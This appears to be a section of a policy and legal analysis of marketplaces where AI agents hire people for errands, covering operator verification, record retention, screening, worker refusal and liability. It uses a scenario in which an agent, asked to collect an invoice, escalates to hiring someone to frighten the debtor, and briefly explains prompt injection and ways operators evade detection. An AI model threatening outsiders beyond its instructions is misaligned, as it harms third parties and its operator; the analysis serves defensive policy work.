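### Who should hold the instruction

The platform never receives what the operator told the agent. It could demand a copy of the conversation, but that would reveal a lot about honest operators, who may request an errand in the middle of a long discussion of their finances. The builder could keep the conversation instead, but would have good reason to get rid of an incriminating one.

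The company that runs the agent is usually the best choice to keep records, because it processes the instruction anyway. Krook notes that an agent also follows standing instructions from its developer, and the company running the agent will often have those too. It may also have a record of how the agent got from "collect the invoice" to "make sure he is frightened". The police could ask for all of this with a warrant, as in the scam-call scenario.

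But that company might become a defendant if its model invented the threat, so others need a way to detect tampering. The platform could store a hash of the instruction, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. If a court orders the company to produce the instruction, an expert can calculate the hash again and compare it with the stored one. The company should add a random number to the text before it is hashed, so that nobody can guess a short instruction and confirm the guess by calculating its hash.

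A central service might hold part of this information. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for payment-card specifications, has released a draft framework for payments by agents. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let payment businesses register and retrieve what a consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). These records would preserve the signed limits, but not necessarily the conversation that led to them.

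Operators who run an agent on their own computers would have to keep the instruction themselves. If they replaced it with a more innocent-looking version, the hash wouldn't match. They could destroy it, but a judge could then ask why they had nothing that matched the hash.

### Split surveillance through one account and through ten

Linking tasks is much easier when the platform knows who is behind each account. Suppose an operator has ten errands posted in a week, all part of watching one man. If the errands come from one verified account, the platform can compare them, and software could alert an employee at the third errand near the same building.

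Suppose the agent uses ten accounts, with one errand each. No account has a suspicious history, so the platform has to compare every errand with every other. An agent can register itself with little more than an email address, so the 100 email accounts from the account-farming listing would be enough to open 100 accounts on the platform.

This produces many more false alarms. Suppose the site carries 1,000 errands that week, and the software finds every pair belonging to the surveillance but also wrongly matches one in 1,000 unrelated pairs. Ten errands form only 45 pairs, while 1,000 errands form 499,500.

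| | Pairs compared | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified accounts | 499,500 | 45 | About 499 | 8% |
| Verified operators, assuming 100 with ten errands each | 4,500 | 45 | About 4 | 91% |

If the marketplace verifies operators, the software compares only errands posted for the same person or company, however many agents they use. An employee would still have to review the matches, because honest operators often order several errands at one address, usually their own.

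A small site could manage without verification. RentAHuman's 303 listings from February 2026 form 45,753 pairs, which would produce about 46 false matches at the same error rate. One person could check those in a morning.

Software can also link accounts that word their tasks similarly. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of nearly identical titles in those listings, and the automated system that had workers phone a library used two different API keys. Comparing wording catches careless operators, but an AI model can easily phrase ten errands differently. Chan and colleagues' links would help if one agent had created the ten accounts through sub-agents, but not if the operator had started ten separate sessions.

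Verification doesn't help if the operator spreads the errands across several marketplaces. A shared identity service or payment network could link the errands, but whoever runs it would then know about everyone's errands, which may be worse than the original problem.

### People who pass the check for somebody else

An operator who doesn't want to give their own name can hire someone else to give theirs, and a hiring marketplace makes that person easy to find. RentAHuman has already carried similar listings. Its referral listings typically paid $4 for passing an identity check. At that price, ten rented identities would cost $40, less than the $100 for ten surveillance errands at $10 each. At the $150 offered for a verified financial account, ten identities would cost $1,500.

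Markets for phone-verified accounts can be large. Research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found that merchants selling them had registered 10% to 20% of the Twitter accounts later flagged as spam. Operators can also steal identities, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns of this risk for agent IDs.

An identity check therefore proves only that a real person passed it. Still, even a rented identity gives the police someone to question, unlike an email address. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but someone earning $4 may not care much about the reputation of an account they never use. Chan and colleagues also compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to stop.

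A platform can make it harder to rent someone else's identity by requiring the name on the payment card to match the verified name. It can also repeat the identity check before risky tasks, so that the person who lent the identity has to be available again. It should refuse listings that ask workers to pass identity checks for others, since these help people evade its own rules. A determined stalker could still use a friend's identity, so the platform should treat verification as one piece of evidence and keep looking for connected errands.

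### Privacy and the European rulings on retained data

The log would show where people live, what they need done and who does it for them. It would also contain photographs of people who never used the site, including the man under surveillance.

European judges have repeatedly struck down laws that required companies to store information about everyone in case the police needed it. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the CJEU annulled a directive under which phone and internet companies had to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive covered practically everybody, whether or not they had a connection to crime, and put too few limits on access to the records. In 2016 the court applied the same reasoning to national laws.

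The most relevant ruling for marketplaces is La Quadrature du Net (2020), in which the CJEU held that a country may not make hosting businesses keep personal data generally and indiscriminately. A law ordering RentAHuman to store every message and photograph for years would probably fail for this reason. But the court was more lenient about data that only identify a user, because they reveal little about the user's private life. In 2024 it also allowed France to make companies store IP addresses to identify people who had infringed copyright, as long as the companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data.

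These rulings are a reason to split the log between the platform and an identity service. The service would hold the operator's name and give the platform only a number, which is enough to link an operator's errands. The platform would keep the text of the listing, the signed limits and the payment record for as long as people can normally sue, which in California is usually two years for an injury. It would delete photographs and location data soon after the deadline for disputes, unless someone had complained. Matching the number to a name would require a court order, and the system would record everyone who looked it up.

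Technology for sharing only part of a record already exists. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent that gives a shop and a card issuer different views of the same authorisation. If the data were divided, a single leak from the platform would not reveal a list of names and errands, though a government could still demand both halves or a thief could steal them.

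### Small platforms, and hirers who leave

Checking every worker's profile would ruin a three-person company, but a duty to check hirers would cover far fewer people. At the $1.50 per check assumed earlier, verifying the 28 accounts behind RentAHuman's programmatic listings in February 2026 would cost $42. Even if a different person had posted each of the other 204 listings, the total would be $348.

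Staff time is a greater burden, because someone has to handle failed checks and answer requests from the police. Shared systems could reduce this work. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and a European project called WE BUILD see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. With these wallets, a marketplace could accept a check that somebody else had already paid for. Lawmakers could also exempt small sites from checks on low-risk tasks, but exempting them from all requirements would be a mistake, since someone can arrange a stalking through a small site as easily as through a large one.

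Some hirers will leave for sites with fewer checks. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research showing that anonymous online markets reliably reappear after police close them, because the demand remains. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse got the job through Telegram and friends, without any marketplace.

Moving to a new site is still difficult, because the site needs workers and a way to pay them, and RentAHuman's rivals have attracted hardly any listings. Payment processors could require the same checks from every marketplace they serve. Marketplaces that refused would have to pay in cryptocurrency, and fewer workers would be willing to use them. Arbel and colleagues similarly suggest shutting unregistered agents out of the ordinary financial system.

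The risk that users will move to a marketplace that doesn't check identity matters least when an agent overreaches, because the builder never wanted a threat made and has no reason to avoid the check.

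## Refusing tasks, and what should follow when a platform fails to

The builder whose agent hired someone to frighten a customer would have passed any identity check, so the platform could have prevented the threat only by refusing the task. To refuse such tasks, a platform can ban categories of task in its published rules, screen the text of each listing, hold tasks that look connected to each other until an employee has checked them, or require a person's approval for risky tasks.

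Screening enforces the bans one listing at a time. A hold deals with tasks that look harmless separately, and it should cover finished work as well as new listings. If software detects a pattern at the third errand, two workers may already have taken their photographs. Workers usually upload these to the platform, which could withhold the photographs from the agent until an employee has looked at all three errands. That wouldn't work if the listing required workers to send their results straight to an outside web address.

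Mehta and Deshkumar also suggest limiting how fast an account can post. At its usual pace, RentAHuman's busiest MCP account could post 20 listings in about nine minutes. With a limit of one listing every ten minutes, it would need more than three hours, which would give an employee time to step in. An operator with ten accounts could still post 20 listings in about ten minutes.

Mehta and Deshkumar would require human approval for listings that exceed a certain price or number of workers, or that involve certain types of task, but they don't specify whose approval. An operator's approval stops listings that the operator never wanted, including those caused by prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no case of this on RentAHuman, though they think any connected agent is exposed to it. But an operator who is using an agent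 to stalk someone would approve the listings himself, so one of the platform's employees needs to approve those.

### What marketplaces ban

On Taskrabbit and Airtasker, people hire people for odd jobs. Terac is closer to RentAHuman because it serves AI agents as well as organisations. The table applies Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy*, Airtasker's *Posters Community Guidelines* and Terac's *Opportunity Policy* (2026) to the three test examples.

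| | Taskrabbit | Airtasker | Terac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account farming | Bans unlawful tasks | Bans unlawful tasks | Bans harmful deception of third parties |
| Split surveillance | Bans harassment and unreasonable risk to others | Bans unlawful tasks | Bans stalking, but allows "physical verification" |
| Agent overreach | Bans threats and intimidation | Bans unlawful tasks | Bans threats and intimidation |
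| Enforcement described | User reports, suspended accounts | User reports, removed tasks, suspended accounts | An AI check before launch and at every edit |

Airtasker also bans intimidation, but only of its members and staff, so only its general rule against unlawful tasks protects a debtor who has never used the site. That rule may not cover account farming if the accounts break only the email provider's terms. The *Content & Acceptable Use Policy* of Claw Earn, another task marketplace, covers this better by banning requests to bypass the terms of other services.

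Airtasker's most useful rules against surveillance tasks are about identity. Members must use the name on their identity documents and may have only one account. Airtasker removes duplicate accounts and cancels their tasks. It also bans private contact details from the public parts of the site, so a target's address should not appear in an open listing.

Terac describes its screening in the most detail. An AI model reads everything a worker would see, including instructions, links and screening questions. If the check fails for technical reasons, Terac launches nothing. Checking edits matters as much as checking new listings, because the builder's agent added "make sure he is frightened" after a worker had accepted an ordinary visit. Terac's check should catch that line, but it might miss it in a private message, because Terac doesn't list private messages among the things it checks.

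A refused listing costs the poster nothing, and Terac invites the poster to edit it and try again. Terac also checks requests for price estimates, so an agent could use them to test different wordings. Repeated or severe violations can lead to a ban from the API, but banning one agent achieves little because, as Krook points out, a user can start a new agent with a new ID. The ban has to apply to the operator, which is another reason to identify the operator.

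### Refusal before the task reaches the platform

The company that supplies the AI model can refuse a task earlier. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. It bans intimidation, abusive debt collection, tracking people's movements without their consent, and getting around other services' terms, so it covers all three test examples. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bans using multiple accounts to evade detection.

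The model is the best place to stop split surveillance because it receives the whole request to find out a person's daily routine, while the platform receives only three errands. An operator can still lie about the reason for the request, or run an openly available model on a private computer. In agent overreach, the operator asks for nothing improper, so a policy that binds the operator helps only if the model also avoids choosing to threaten someone.

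Anthropic's policy also requires that a qualified person review an AI's recommendation to hire or reject a candidate before anyone acts on it, and that the candidate be told about the AI's role. The policy doesn't mention one-off errands. If it covers them, an operator who lets a Claude agent choose a worker on its own, an option RentAHuman advertises, is breaking it.

### One flag in six

Mehta and Deshkumar's seven screening rules flagged 51 abusive listings and one benign one. Since 252 of the 303 listings were benign, the false alarm rate was about 0.4%. But about 17% of all the listings were abusive. On a site where abuse is much rarer, the same false alarm rate would mean that a much larger share of flagged listings were benign.

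Suppose a larger marketplace has 100,000 listings, of which 100 are bad. The filter catches 80% of the bad listings, or 80. It also flags about 396 of the 99,900 benign listings (0.4%). Only 80 of the 476 flags are correct, about one in six. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the share of bad listings changes.

| Bad listings per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
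|---|---|---|---|
| 16,832 (the share in Mehta and Deshkumar's data) | 13,465 | 330 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 393 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 397 | 2% |

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from a single false alarm. The data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.2%, and at that rate only one flag in 28 would be correct. The rules would probably do worse on listings that Mehta and Deshkumar hadn't already seen.

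A platform should therefore have someone review most flagged listings rather than refuse them automatically. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends five minutes on each of the 476 flags, the work takes about 40 hours and costs roughly $15 for each bad listing caught. Refusing all 476 listings automatically would turn away 396 honest ones. At an assumed loss of $50 each, that comes to almost $250 per bad listing caught. That might be worth paying to prevent an assault, but hardly to prevent the use of fake Instagram followers.

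The 80% catch rate is an average across kinds of abuse. Account farming is easy to catch. Mehta and Deshkumar's rule for account-creation wording flagged eight listings and their rule for shared credentials flagged four, all correctly. Splitting the order into smaller listings would avoid a rule about the number of workers, but not one about shared credentials.

Most split surveillance would be among the 20 bad listings that get through. A stalker and an estate agent might ask for a photograph of the same house in the same words. A filter that reads only the text can't tell the two requests apart, and a stricter one would block the estate agent too. The request JURIST describes, to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, might look suspicious, but an AI agent could instead ask for a count and photographs of everyone who leaves between eight and nine. The evidence is in how the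 errands connect, so the platform needs to compare them.

### What workers should know, and how they can refuse

Workers can also refuse tasks, and they sometimes notice things that no filter can detect, such as a frightened person at the door. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to label software accurately, show which channel a listing came through, and warn workers about risky kinds of task. RentAHuman could easily show the channel, which it already records. Anthropic's policy helps with conversations because it requires agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI.

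Labeling tasks posted by AI agents is useful because workers then know that a person may not have read the task. A worker could then ask the agent's operator to confirm it, preferably through the platform, since the agent could invent an answer. The label should not suggest that software is more dangerous than a person, because people using the website posted some of the worst listings on RentAHuman.

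Refusing must not cost the worker money. For safety reasons, Taskrabbit's delivery service bans tasks such as moving items over 300 pounds or disconnecting a gas line. According to Taskrabbit's *What should I do if I am on a task*, if a worker discovers a banned task on arrival, the customer pays the full price and the worker still gets compensation. On an agent marketplace, the platform could use the escrow to pay a worker who refused an unlawful $35 errand.

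Some workers would make up complaints to get paid without working, so the marketplace would need an employee to check each claim. A worker who was honestly mistaken might go unpaid but should not get a worse rating. Airtasker lets both sides review each other after a cancellation, which could discourage workers from backing out. Amazon Mechanical Turk has a link for reporting tasks and reserves the right to withhold funds on suspicion. If a hiring marketplace also withheld funds, it should pay an innocent worker before returning anything to the hirer.

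A platform may also have to warn workers about a danger it knows of. Two men used a networking site for models to lure a woman to a false audition, where they drugged and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner had known about the men and warned nobody. In 2016, in Doe v. Internet Brands, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the owner to remove or edit anything. She still had to show that the owner had a duty to warn her. A hiring marketplace is in much the same position if it learns that an operator is luring workers to an address.

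### When a third party should have to prevent a wrong

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) coined the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. A marketplace is a gatekeeper in this sense because it can withhold the listing, the worker or the payment.

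A gatekeeper's ability to stop a wrong is not enough to justify holding it liable. Liability makes most sense when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse, its refusal would prevent the harm, and it can detect the wrong at reasonable cost. The first two conditions hold for most unlawful tasks on a site like RentAHuman, because an anonymous operator is hard to punish and a platform that takes a cut of every job loses money by refusing one.

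The test examples differ on the other two conditions. Account farming is easy to detect, but the operator can easily advertise elsewhere. Split surveillance is hard to detect, and a stalker who is refused can follow the man himself, though at greater risk of being seen. In agent overreach, a refusal usually prevents the harm entirely, because the operator never wanted the threat. The main risk is that the agent tries again with milder wording.

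*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) objects that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, including liability for the wrongdoers themselves. That is very hard to prove. The objection was about corporate misconduct, where the company is easy to find, so it is weaker against a marketplace full of anonymous hirers. It becomes stronger as the marketplace verifies them, because a platform that can identify an agent's operator gives the victim someone else to sue.

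### Five rules for a platform that fails to refuse

JURIST raises the concern that a platform could avoid responsibility by disclaiming it in the terms of service. A disclaimer can bind operators and workers, who have accepted those terms, but not the man being watched. Whether he can sue depends on which liability rule applies. The table gives the likely results if an outside agent wrote the listings.

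| Rule | Account farming | Split surveillance | Agent overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Liability after notice | Liable if it ignores a clear complaint | Rarely liable, because nobody knows what to report | Not liable for the first threat, but perhaps for a repeat |
| Negligence | Careless, but the victim's loss is only financial | Liable if a careful platform would have connected the errands | Liable if the wording was plain |
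| Immunity for reasonable steps | Immune if it screens properly | Depends on which steps count | Probably immune if a good filter missed the threat |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable, even if the agent disguised the job |

Full immunity lets a platform moderate imperfectly without fearing a lawsuit over each mistake. It also protects a platform that doesn't try to moderate. *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) describes a dating site that ignored more than 50 reports about a user impersonating another man. Hundreds of strangers came to the victim's home and workplace expecting sex. Somebody could misuse a hiring marketplace in the same way by posting errands at an enemy's address.

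Liability after notice holds a platform responsible for ignoring reports, without requiring it to search for anything. But an errand can be over within an hour, long before a complaint arrives. The people most likely to be harmed often never see the listing, so the rule depends heavily on workers being willing to report. The rule also gives platforms a reason to remove anything that attracts a complaint, including lawful work that a competitor has reported falsely.

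A negligence rule can cover harm that nobody reported, and the care it requires varies with the size of the platform and the cost of precautions. The drawback is that a platform can't be sure what was reasonable until after a trial, when knowing about the harm makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. A cautious company might respond by refusing every errand near a private home.

Citron and Wittes proposed a compromise that would rewrite Section 230 to protect only a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". They argued that this threatens free speech less than critics fear, because newspapers manage without any such immunity. They also offered a narrower amendment that would remove protection only from site operators who purposefully encourage abuses such as cyberstalking and sex trafficking, or who know that their sites mainly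 host such material. An ordinary hiring marketplace would keep its immunity under that version.

The broader proposal is ambiguous in a way that matters for split surveillance. Its wording refers to unlawful uses in general, but Citron and Wittes later describe it as requiring reasonable steps against "the illegality of which plaintiffs are complaining". A marketplace that screens well for fraud but never compares errands would keep its immunity under the general reading and might lose it under the specific one. The specific reading is better for victims, but it brings the rule close to ordinary negligence and makes early dismissal of a lawsuit less likely.

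Citron (2023) acknowledged that the 2017 article had not worked out how reasonableness would operate in practice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* supports a similar condition but raises concerns about the cost of weak lawsuits. It proposes a regulator to oversee the duty of care, and a safe harbour or presumption to protect platforms. For a hiring marketplace, the approved steps could include checking edits, answering workers' reports and comparing errands near private homes. A fixed list would make the law predictable, but it could protect a platform that ran only seven outdated keyword rules. The list would also give platforms a reason to moderate, even though their moderation records might later be used as evidence of what they knew.

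Strict liability would compensate victims even if every precaution had failed. The economic argument for it, given in a FindLaw text on employers' liability for their staff, is that making the business pay when the wrongdoer can't forces it to include the harm in its costs. A platform made to pay would then look for precautions that no court had thought of. Agent overreach with a disguised threat is a case in which an agent departs from its instructions and harms an outsider. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, has published a discussion of this kind of case. Participants noted that a negligence claim could fail because it was unclear who was at fault or because nobody could have foreseen the agent's actions.

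Strict liability could cost too much for cheap errands. If one job in 10,000 causes $100,000 of harm, strict liability adds an average of $10 to the cost of each job. The platform's fee on a $10 errand would have to rise from an assumed $2 to $12, more than the worker earns. If screening stopped 80% of the harm, the added cost would fall to $2 per job. A new platform might also be unable to pay a claim. At $2 each, RentAHuman's first 5,500 jobs would have brought in $11,000, about a ninth of one $100,000 claim. Strict liability would therefore need compulsory insurance, and insurers might refuse to cover a marketplace that lets anonymous agents post whatever they like.

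A negligence rule fits the test examples better than the alternatives, as does immunity for platforms that take reasonable steps, with a clear list of the minimum steps required. Either would hold a platform liable for publishing a listing it should obviously have refused, but not for missing one that no careful business could have detected. European lawmakers would have to draft a narrow duty to compare errands, because EU law forbids imposing a general duty to monitor on platforms.

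### Proposals written for agents

Recent proposals mostly regulate the agent's provider and protect agents from unfair exclusion. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep auditable records and avoid foreseeable harm. Covered platforms would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as human users. The bill focuses on shopping and similar consumer services, and was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote. It doesn't settle who pays when an agent acts without authority, so it wouldn't help the frightened debtor.

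*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among the provider, the account holder and the platform. The provider would be liable for an agent that exceeded its permission, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or unlawful use. High-risk providers might need insurance or a bond. The platform would be responsible for careless security and for arbitrarily excluding certified agents, but the proposal gives it no duty to refuse a harmful task. This division works well when an agent exceeds its permission and the provider can be found. It is too lenient on a marketplace that publishes a task such as "scare him into paying", because the platform has the listing on its server, while the provider may never see it.

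*Operational Agency* (2026) places more responsibility on the platform. It treats letting agents interact without moderation as a design choice, subject to the same duty of care as a developer's decision to leave out content filters. It also argues that free speech is a weaker reason for immunity when the speakers are agents without legal personality. That argument is persuasive when an agent invents a threat, since no person meant to express it, but less so when an operator dictates a lawful job advertisement to an agent, because the operator is still speaking and workers still want to read the offer.

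*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) is about a different kind of marketplace, where users download add-ons for their agents. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious add-ons in one of these marketplaces. Such an add-on might make an honest operator's agent hire people for somebody else, so screening add-ons carefully would reduce the number of bad listings that reach a hiring platform.

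Rules against excluding agents could conflict with a duty to refuse tasks. Under the AI AGENT Act, platforms would have to report denials of access to the Federal Trade Commission, which could review them. *Delegation Rights* would require logged reasons for refusals. A marketplace could easily explain blocking an agent that posted a plain threat, but if it blocked one because three errands seemed to involve following the same man, it would need a way to explain this to the regulator without showing the operator how to avoid detection.
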